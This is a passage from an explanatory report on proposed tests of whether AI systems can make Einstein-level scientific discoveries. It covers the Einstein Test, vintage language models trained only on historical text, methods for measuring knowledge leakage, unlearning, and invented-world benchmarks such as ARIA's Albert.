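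Kitano has a strict standard for autonomy. He describes Adam, the yeast robot, and Eve, a later robot that screened drugs, as automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail. *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a 2025 Scientific American article, reports a test of 57 AI agents by Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues. The agents completed specific research tasks about 70 per cent of the time, but their success rate fell to 1 per cent when they had to take a project from the initial idea to a full report. A project with 13 independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, would also succeed about 1 per cent of the time, since 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01. These figures are too old to describe today's agents, but they show how much harder a test becomes when nobody corrects the system's mistakes between steps.

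The judges would in effect be the Nobel committees. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding, according to the same *Nature* article, republished in Scientific American. An AI can't formally win, because the rules restrict the prizes to living people, organisations and institutions. Kitano treats the prize as a symbol and would consider the challenge practically achieved once a committee had reason to be confused about who a potential winner was. He imagines a developer inventing a human identity for an AI scientist, and points out that the identity of Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, is unknown.

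This test would be slow. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to the developers of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, four years after they presented it. One prize also wouldn't be enough for Kitano, who wants a continuous flow of discoveries.

Kitano expects an AI scientist to make major discoveries by generating and checking as many hypotheses as possible, including ones that look unimportant, because a major discovery may depend on several minor ones that no ambitious scientist would bother to make. Critics might call this brute force, but he replies that people once said the same about chess, before programs using massive computing power and machine learning beat the best chess and Go players. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the range of possible hypotheses has no clear limits and experiments cost more than moves in a game.

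### The Einstein Test, step by step

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed using the great breakthroughs of the past as an answer key. They presented the test as a way to detect potential "superintelligence", meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans. Harel and the computer scientist Peter Stone joined them for a revised version in May 2026, which asks only whether an AI can produce transformative science. The procedure is as follows:

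1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen, so the developers can't tune the system to it.
3. The committee supplies all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
4. The testing team asks the system to address the problems that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
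5. A separate team of experts acts as a research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment, they provide it, as long as people of the period could have done the experiment. If not, the system can devise a new method, and the team has to get the experiment done.
6. The test ends when the system says it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up.
7. The examiners formally verify the answer and compare it with the original discovery. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

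The fifth step improves on handing over a finished dataset because the system has to decide what is worth measuring. In the 2025 version, the experts could also refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did. Benrimoh and colleagues let the system give up because they want it to judge when further effort is pointless, as a human researcher would, and because they don't want it to know that an answer exists.

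The fourth step is difficult because a question can reveal part of the answer. Both versions suggest that examiners could test for special relativity by asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is one of the theory's most surprising conclusions, not an observation that puzzled physicists before 1905, so the question would give away a large part of the answer. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians of science to help write the questions, and historians could catch problems like this one.

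They also exclude some discoveries as targets, such as penicillin, which was found by chance, and the periodic table, which they consider the product of exhaustive search. They think calling such a search intelligent would strain the meaning of the word. A machine that found a cure for Alzheimer's disease by trying everything could meet Kitano's challenge, but they would not consider that discovery a good test of a machine's creativity.

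The revised proposal includes a later, prospective test. A system, ideally one that has already passed the historical test, would receive all current knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough in a chosen area. The authors argue that past performance is the best predictor of future performance, so success with old discoveries could signal success with new ones.

Events have not followed that order. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, while attempts at historical tests had mostly failed. These results are compatible because the historical tests used models trained only on old text. Benrimoh and colleagues had already conceded that a system might fail with the limited data of an earlier period and still produce major insights with today's data.

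### General relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a simpler version in a February 2026 discussion at the Indian Institute of Science, transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026). He would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He considers this a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He thought AI was still a few years away from passing.

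Hassabis's proposal is more a thought experiment than a procedure. He didn't specify who would judge the answer, what the prompt would be or whether the system could ask for experiments. He also announced the target in advance, so developers could prepare for it. The Einstein Test's second step is meant to prevent such preparation.

The choice of 1911 makes a large difference because by the end of that year Einstein had already published special relativity, his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and a calculation showing that gravity should bend light. He still had to conclude that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it, which took him until November 1915. It would be spectacular if a system did the same, but it would have started with several of Einstein's own ideas, which a system with a 1904 cutoff would also have to find.

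Hassabis intended his test to be this hard. In a Davos interview reported in heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said an AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, and that solving an equation or a conjecture was not enough. At the Indian Institute of Science, he said scientific taste, which includes asking the right question, is probably the hardest thing in science. His test would measure taste only if the system turned to gravity on its own, because a prompt asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would already contain Einstein's question.

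### Testing for good questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wants to test the questions that AI asks. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he writes that he was always a straight-A student and was shocked to find, when he started his doctorate, that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict what his professors would ask in an exam but struggled to question what they had taught him. He thinks most tests of AI reward the same talent for exams, because they consist of difficult questions with known answers.

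Wolf wants to measure whether a model can challenge what it learned in training, explore bold counterfactual assumptions, draw general proposals from tiny hints and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. He suggests that one way might be to choose a recent discovery that the model shouldn't know about and see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He doesn't specify a judge or a passing score, and says how to design such a test is an open question.

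Examiners could use a recent discovery as an answer key by checking whether the model's questions include the one that led to it. They would need to limit the number of questions, because a list of ten thousand would probably include the right one by accident. A better question that no scientist had yet pursued would not match the key, so the examiners would have to judge its promise themselves.

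Solving open problems wouldn't satisfy Wolf. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo impressed experts with a surprising move, known as "move 37". Wolf considers it a straight-A answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and says an Einstein-level achievement would be more like inventing Go. Fortune (2025) reported that he sees truly original questions as the scientific equivalent. He also predicted that AI would soon write a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but said he would not count it as a paradigm shift.

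Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called an AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture a genuine conceptual advance, according to 张, because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. He added that the AI, unlike Einstein, was still combining ideas from the existing literature. So an AI can contribute new concepts while answering somebody else's question, and a test based only on the questions would miss them.

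### Who decides whether two theories are equivalent?

The Einstein Test is the most complete of these proposals, and its five authors claim that it provides a clear, falsifiable criterion: either the system reproduces the breakthrough or it doesn't. They also list matters that they leave to historians, AI experts and leading scientists:

- limits on time and resources
- how to select the experts and the breakthroughs
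- how to assemble the earlier knowledge and keep later information out of it
- how to determine whether the system has reproduced the discovery
- how many challenges, and of what kind, a system must complete to pass

The last two are the pass criterion itself, so for now the test has a yes-or-no answer only in principle.

The 2025 version restricts the test to physics and mathematics, where experts can sometimes prove that two theories are equivalent. In quantum mechanics, for example, Werner Heisenberg's 1925 formulation used tables of numbers and Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 formulation used waves, but Schrödinger soon showed that they were mathematically equivalent. A system that produced either one should clearly pass. The 2025 version also mentions evolution as an example of a transformative breakthrough, but the equivalence criterion fits evolution badly because Darwin stated his theory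 in prose. A committee would have to compare two long arguments and decide whether they made the same point.

Even special relativity, the authors' main example, causes trouble. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists believed carried light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. By 1904 he had arrived at essentially these formulas:

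x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here *x* and *t* are the position and time of an event for one observer, and *x′* and *t′* are the values for a second observer moving at speed *v*. The speed of light is *c*, and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Einstein derived the same formulas in 1905. Both theories predict that an object moving at 30 kilometres per second, the Earth's speed around the Sun, shortens by about five parts in a billion.

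Lorentz's and Einstein's theories differ in what the formulas mean. Lorentz treated *t′* as a mathematical aid, whereas Einstein took it to be the time a moving clock shows and had no need for the ether. A formal comparison of the equations doesn't detect this change, which was the breakthrough. A complete collection of pre-1905 physics would also include Lorentz's formulas, so a system could submit them with small changes and claim formal equivalence. To fail the system, the examiners would have to judge its interpretation, as they would with an agent that found Brahe's planetary system instead of Kepler's.

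One could distinguish the two by asking what people can do with the idea. RAND's commentary describes a conceptual discovery as one that makes people say "I get it now" after hearing the explanation, and lets them add insights. Einstein's interpretation passes easily because general relativity built on it. But that became clear only ten years later, and a committee judging a machine's theory would need to decide much sooner.

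The opposite problem arises when a theory fits the evidence but isn't equivalent to the accepted one. In 1961 the physicists Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory of gravity that adds an extra field to general relativity. Setting one of its constants high enough brings its predictions arbitrarily close to Einstein's. Suppose a system given the physics of 1911 had produced this theory. The theory would have explained every measurement available in 1915 and for decades afterwards, but its equations aren't equivalent to Einstein's and don't supersede them. The system would therefore fail under the rule, even though a physicist who had published such a theory at the time would have become famous.

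张 reports that Mullainathan suggests judging a system's theories by their simplicity and the range of things they explain, as well as by their predictions. This would be fairer to the Brans-Dicke theory, but would still rank Einstein's theory higher because it is simpler. It would also grade systems by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Benrimoh and colleagues themselves suggested supplementing some tests with a continuous score, such as how closely a system predicts an orbit or the mass of a particle. Such scores need care, because a model can predict orbits accurately without having found the law behind them.

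### How many breakthroughs, and how difficult?

In the 2025 version, Benrimoh and colleagues call reproducing a single breakthrough remarkable and five or ten extraordinary. The revised version gives no number. One success would show that a system can sometimes reproduce a breakthrough, provided no information about it had leaked into the training data. Failures are harder to interpret. Even a very capable system, with a one-in-three chance of reproducing any given breakthrough, would fail five tests in a row about 13 per cent of the time. Many more tests would be expensive, because each one needs its own historical collection and a newly trained model.

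A larger problem is that the targets are so difficult. Thousands of physicists in 1905 had much the same evidence as Einstein, and nearly all of them would have failed a test that required them to discover special relativity, though they could still make other discoveries. Such a test can identify an extraordinary discoverer, but it can't define the ability to discover, because almost every scientist would fail it, including most Nobel laureates.

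The designers can answer part of this objection. They set out to detect transformative science, which they say only a few celebrated people have achieved, and in 2025 they stated that failing the test doesn't rule out the ability. A machine's advantages might also justify a higher bar, since no human could read everything written before 1905. Hassabis instead answers that his standard is what the human brain's architecture makes possible, which Einstein showed includes general relativity. That works as a definition of AGI, but it compares one machine with the best work of the entire species.

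A range of targets would be more informative than relativity alone. The committee could include ordinary findings from the physics journals of 1905, the kind that earned a doctorate or a modest reputation, along with intermediate ones and a few famous breakthroughs. If a system reproduced most of the ordinary findings and none of the famous ones, the examiners would have good evidence that it could do the work of a competent physicist. From the Einstein Test, they would learn only that it had failed.

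## Can a language model be kept from knowing the discovery it is asked to make?

A rediscovery test works only if the system hasn't already been given the answer. The Einstein Test would give the system everything known before a breakthrough and nothing later. Benrimoh and colleagues call preparing such a dataset "obviously nontrivial". Several researchers have tried to train language models on historical text alone, but so far these models have been weak, and some have turned out to contain later information.

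### Telling a modern model that it is 1900

The easiest approach is to tell an ordinary model that the year is 1900 and that it may use only what people knew then. This doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever it learned about relativity can still affect what it writes. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only causally.

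A model playing a physicist of 1900 can easily avoid the word "relativity", but it will find it much harder not to treat the Michelson-Morley experiment as the important clue, when physicists of the time had many other puzzles to choose from. Picking out the right clue is a large part of the discovery, so a model that hides only the conclusion could pass the test without having made the discovery itself.

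Training a modern model further on old books doesn't solve the problem either. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) cites Ted Underwood and colleagues, who argue that neither prompting nor such training removes anachronism.

Another option is to keep the modern model and choose targets too recent for it to have read about. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tested how well AI systems come up with research ideas, letting them retrieve only papers published before 1 January 2026 and using later papers as targets. Limiting retrieval doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the researchers also gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what each paper contained. They found no evidence of reliable recall.

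But ten papers is a small sample. If a model knew a quarter of the later papers, about 6 per cent of random samples of ten would include none of the papers it knew, so *IdeaScientist* doesn't present the check as proof that the model knew none of them. Testing on later papers preserves the full ability of a modern model, but it can't be used for relativity or any other famous old discovery.

### How to build a vintage model

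A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. Its weights start as random numbers, so in principle it can learn only what its builders give it. In practice, nearly every step of building it can let in information from after that date.

To keep a discovery out of a model's training data, the model's builders first have to find out when each text was written. Liu wanted to train a model on classical Chinese from before 1840, but the open collections of such texts carry no publication dates. He therefore assigned many books to the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The collection ended up with very little from the two centuries before 1840 and a fair amount from later. When Liu gave the model a list of reign names ending with the one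 current in 1840, its most likely continuation was the next name, which came into use in 1851.

For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. This model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the collection. A program then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishing houses or modern scholars. The finished collection has 12,262 books.

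English books usually come with a date, but it can be wrong. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, mostly on books that Harvard Library had scanned. For a journal or other series, the date in the catalogue may be the year of the first volume, so volumes printed decades after 1913 could end up in the training data. The researchers traced two of the model's leaks to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

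An old book may also contain newer text, such as an editor's foreword, footnotes or a library stamp. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) used a program that removes whole documents when it detects anachronistic sequences of words in them.

Transcription causes a different problem. Nobody published digitally in 1900, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, so the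 team is developing its own transcription system.

Even the way a model divides up words can leak later knowledge. A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokenizer built from later text can use fewer tokens for terms that became common only after the cutoff. A separate entry for "photon" would be a hint, though a much fainter one than a leaked physics textbook. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their tokenizer from the historical collection.

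After this training, the model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers normally teach this with modern conversations, which would bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues instead used questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the model's answers, and trained the model to give answers that would rate higher. Finally, they trained it on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour, and an earlier version wrote in "listicles" after training.

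Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule. Each answer in their training examples had to come from a historical passage and could contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, but people checked them for leaks. The restriction seems to have lowered the quality of the model's answers only a little. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) chose TypewriterLM's answers over those of a less restricted vintage model, GPT-1900, in 46.5 per cent of comparisons.

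### Machina Mirabilis

Machina Mirabilis, a 2026 project by the independent researcher Michael Hla, is the most direct attempt so far at a test like Hassabis's. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla prepared one version for physics. After the general training, he trained the model further on physics texts and then on examples of the kind of answer he wanted. In the last stage, he gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including radioactive decay, the spectrum of light from hot bodies, and the photoelectric effect. An LLM judge scored the model's answers, and he used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning.

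In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, whereas higher-frequency light does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose energy is proportional to the light's frequency.

张 reports that Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's packets, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency that made his idea testable. The suggestion might also have come from the model's training data. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and training data on the physics of the 1890s could well include his explanation. An examiner who checked only for leaks from after 1900 would miss this.

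Hla also gave the model the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. A person in a closed lift cannot tell whether their feet press on the floor because of gravity or because the lift is accelerating upwards. If the model replies that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, it has received most of that idea in the prompt. It would be more impressive if the examiner mentioned only that all objects fall at the same rate, and the model came up with the lift itself.

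Some hints are hard to avoid. A model with a cutoff of 1900 can't have read the later measurements of the photoelectric effect that Einstein used, so somebody has to supply them. But selecting those measurements from everything physicists learned in the following years is a hint about where to look. Letting the model request experiments, as in the Einstein Test, would reduce this problem, although a small model may not be able to request useful ones.

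The judge can leak the answer too. Suppose the model writes ten explanations of the photoelectric effect, nine about vibrations in the ether and one that vaguely mentions packets. If the judge knows modern physics and scores the tenth higher, training will make the model more likely to mention packets. After enough rounds, it could routinely propose packets of light without having read about them. A judge that rewarded only coherent reasoning would leak less, but it might still rate the modern explanation as more coherent.

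Choosing the highest-scoring of many saved versions of a model also tends to inflate the result, unless a fresh set of problems confirms it. The card describes a version saved at step 385, where its score on the physics evaluation peaked at 0.58, and lists a later version as better.

Despite this help, the model usually failed. According to 张, it produced plausible-sounding physics but mostly imitated the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

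GPT-1900's general ability was also low. Luo and colleagues tested it on difficult grade-school science questions, most of which offer four possible answers. It got 23.9 per cent right, about what it would get by guessing. A model this weak would be very unlikely to discover relativity, so its failure provides almost no evidence about whether a stronger model could.

Hla also trained a related model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, which Hla published under the account name mhla, the model was exposed to Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work but not to special relativity. It is a fairer candidate for rediscovering special relativity because Einstein also knew much of that work, but Hla's other difficulties with prompts and grading would remain.

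### talkie and its modern twin

talkie, released in April 2026, is much larger. It has 13 billion parameters, and Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. The model has therefore read about relativity, but it could in principle be asked for later ideas. The team suggests the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computer that Turing described in 1936.

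They first ran a simpler test of whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. They put a few example programs in Python, a language from 1991, into the prompt and asked for a new program. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, but larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones.

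All the correct programs were very simple. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. talkie copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understood the idea of an inverse function. Luck could also explain it, since talkie had 100 attempts and only needed to change one character. Still, this is a good kind of test for a vintage model because a computer can check the answer and old books are unlikely to contain Python.

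Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number skills.

A twin like this would be useful in a rediscovery test. If an examiner gave both models the evidence that led to Turing's machine and even the twin, which has probably read the answer, couldn't explain where the evidence leads, then the task is too hard for a model of that size, and talkie's failure means little. The comparison is imperfect because web pages differ from old books in more than their date. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff.

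talkie also shows how difficult filtering is. Levine and colleagues published an exchange in which it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933, so leaked knowledge can be unreliable in its details and still give away the main fact. The 13-billion-parameter model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but that would be true only if their filters were perfect.

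They planned to release a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They do not appear to have released it publicly. In September 2026, Yakura and colleagues were still using the 13-billion-parameter talkie and described it as one of the largest vintage models. Whether the larger model would do better at discovery is therefore still unknown.

### Measuring what leaked

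One way to look for leakage is to measure a model's surprise at text about later events. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If the probability of a passage is *p*, its surprise in bits is −log₂ *p*, so a passage with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. Dividing the surprise by the length of the passage makes long and short passages comparable.

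Luo and colleagues applied this to 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff for the vintage models and stayed higher afterwards, while it stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model. This is good evidence that the vintage models were not trained on most of the later history, but an average can't rule out that they were trained on some of it.

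The researchers therefore also asked the models directly. They described an event, asked what it was and what year it happened, and had another language model mark the answers. Under the strict marking, an answer had to give the right year and correct information beyond the description; the relaxed marking didn't require the year. The table compares the three largest vintage models they tested.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Hard science questions correct | Events before the cutoff recalled (strict) | Events after the cutoff recalled (relaxed) |
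|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% | 0.9% |

(The science scores are for the models before conversational training. The other scores are for the versions that answer questions, and for TypewriterLM the one with the larger set of training examples.)

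The last column is only weak evidence that later events stayed out of the training data. In the column before it, TypewriterLM recalled only about one in sixteen of the earlier events under the strict marking, so it would probably also fail to recall most of the later events that had leaked into its training data. Under the same marking, talkie recalled no later events, although it is known to have learned about Roosevelt's presidency.

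Liu made a more careful comparison for Lüshi-1840, using a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that wasn't in the training data. For each period, he divided Lüshi-1840's surprise per character by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, to help correct for passages that are hard for any model to predict. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. The same calculation for four modern models gave factors between 0.99 and 1.01.

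Liu trained two smaller models to check that missing sources caused this rise, one on the same collection as Lüshi-1840 and the other on that collection plus 2.7 per cent more text, mostly court records from 1821 onwards. The extra text reduced the rise from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models scored almost the same for each decade before the 1820s and then diverged. The measure is therefore affected by the text about a period in a model's training data.

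However, it doesn't detect small leaks. Liu searched the finished collection for signs of later writing that his cleaning program had not checked for. He found notes from 1914 and 1921, at least four whole books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. His tests of the model revealed none of this material.

The curve can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model look ignorant of a period it was not kept from reading about. SikuGPT2-v1 was first trained on modern Chinese text and then on a collection of old books completed in 1782, yet its surprise also rose for events from the 1820s onwards.

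General questions about later history are therefore not enough to check a model before a discovery test. Only one test caught the contamination in Liu's first model, and it gave the model a list of reign names and had it supply the next one. An examiner testing for relativity could similarly have the model complete sentences from physics textbooks, and could search the training text for Einstein's name and for mentions of people in accelerating lifts. This would catch the obvious leaks, but not a footnote that explains the idea in unfamiliar words.

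### Clean text and capable models

If the builders of a vintage model let in too much text, some of it will contain the answer, and the model may pass the test without making the discovery itself. If they exclude too much, they will have too little text to train a capable model, and it may fail for that reason alone. Badly scanned pages make the shortage of usable text worse.

The supply of old text is also limited. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens and went through them about two and a half times during training. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think would be enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than today's vintage models but still far behind the AI systems that have solved open problems in mathematics.

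Much of the available text is of little use for physics. The Royal Society's papers make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training data, although the Harvard books also include science. Planck and Einstein published their most important early work in German, while talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text. An English-only model with a 1911 cutoff would miss much of the discussion Einstein took part in. Adding other languages helps, but each needs its own experts and cleaning. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish collection from before 1918 with 3.1 billion words, which is small by the standards of language models.

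Larger models won't remove the dilemma by themselves, because a model that learns more from its training text also learns more from the leaks. In the table, the models that recalled more earlier events also recalled more later ones. Three models with different cutoffs can't establish a trend, but Luo and colleagues expect leakage to worsen with scale.

Some of the apparent weakness of vintage models comes from the tests rather than the models. Luo and colleagues used a test that asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and had Claude rewrite some of the questions in the language of an earlier period. On the original test, the vintage model talkie scored 49.8 per cent and the modern model Qwen3-4B scored 65.9 per cent. On the rewritten questions, they scored 52.3 and 54.0 per cent. An examiner who writes to a vintage model in modern English could therefore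 mistake its unfamiliarity with the style for a lack of ability.

Testing several models with different cutoffs would also help. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, the Ranke-4B family consists of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. An examiner could ask them to explain a discovery from the 1920s. If the models trained on texts about it did no better than the earlier ones, the question would be too hard for the whole family. If only the later models succeeded, the earlier models' failure would be stronger evidence that they couldn't make the discovery, because models of the same size could explain it after training on the answer.

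If a model passes, the examiner could check for leakage by searching the training data for passages that might have given the idea away, removing them and training the model again. If it still made the discovery, leakage would be a much less plausible explanation. Lüshi-1840 took only 21 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so retraining is practical for small models. Retraining a large one would be expensive, but a convincing rediscovery of relativity would surely justify it.

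The failures so far don't support a general conclusion about language models. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they are structurally incapable of the leap that led to general relativity. He may be right, but models that struggle with grade-school science would fail a test of that leap even if he were wrong.

### Removing the knowledge from a modern model

The alternative is to remove the discovery from a capable modern model by unlearning, as Zhao and colleagues tried with 20 famous algorithms. This avoids the shortage of old text, because the model can keep its language, mathematics and programming. But it is hard to confirm that the knowledge is gone, as their results for Huffman coding showed.

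A model that no longer answers questions about a topic may still have the knowledge but not use it in those particular situations. The examiner would have to ask in many different ways, and ideally also check whether a little further training on related material restores the knowledge. If the model relearns it much faster than a new model could learn it, the unlearning probably hid the knowledge rather than removed it.

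It is also unclear how much to remove. An algorithm such as Huffman coding is fairly self-contained, but relativity has consequences throughout modern physics and engineering. Satellite navigation has to correct for its effects on clocks, and particle accelerators depend on it. If the model kept those facts, it could work backwards from them to the theory, which would be much easier than what Einstein did. If the examiner removed them too, the model would lose a large part of twentieth-century physics, and perhaps some of the ability that made it worth using.

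Unlearning therefore seems better suited to small, separate discoveries than to the breakthroughs in the Einstein Test. A vintage model is still the cleaner approach for those breakthroughs, and developers may be able to make one more capable without giving it modern text. They could train it by reinforcement learning on algebra and geometry problems that a computer program can mark. The program's marks would carry no information about relativity, unlike the opinions of a judge trained on modern physics. Developers would still need to check the problems for modern ideas, and nobody yet knows how much such training would improve a model trained on so little text.

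## Do invented laws and disguised problems avoid prior knowledge?

Vintage models are weak, and unlearning may not remove all of the knowledge. An examiner can instead test a capable modern model by changing the problem. The examiner can invent a world with its own laws for the model to discover by experiment, or take a real discovery and remove the names that would let the model recognise it. Invented laws stop a model from reciting the answer, at least until somebody publishes them. Disguises are less reliable. For example, renaming every symbol was not enough to disguise relativity.

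### BACON and the prepared-data objection

Programs were rediscovering laws of nature long before language models existed. Around 1980, the computer scientist Pat Langley's program BACON found several in tables of numbers by looking for combinations of quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. Starting from the planets' distances from the Sun (*D*) and their orbital periods (*P*), these two rules lead to Kepler's third law:

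| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides them. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is almost exactly the same for every planet.

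AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, recovered all 100 equations that they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part for BACON by giving it only the relevant data, already in a convenient form. Kepler, by contrast, had to pick out distances and periods from everything astronomers knew or believed about the planets. AI Feynman's tables also contained the right variables from the start. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how automated discovery systems decide what to accept, adds that BACON searched a fixed language of terms and that AI Feynman invented no new terms.

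At least neither program could have remembered the answer, because neither had read any physics, but a language model might recognise Kepler's third law as soon as it was given the table. Newer tests try to solve both problems by inventing the laws and making the model collect its own data.

### Albert's five worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, built such a test in 2026. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a group of language-model agents that experiment in five virtual worlds. The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects, but each has about five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth. The agents have three to six fictitious instruments in each world.

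One agent makes the first observations. Another, the Theorist, then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them. The Director chooses one, and the Technician carries out the experiment. They repeat this until 24 hours have passed or the Director decides they have found every rule.

The results varied a lot between worlds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two chemistry rules but every causal relationship. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and there were some that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over about six months of model releases, so these results from June 2026 probably understate what the best models can do now.

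The scoring is lenient. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with an even chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 per run on average, but its best of three runs would average about 3.4. Wrong rules also don't lower the score, so an agent could improve its chances by submitting a long list of guesses. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to penalise false claims in future versions.

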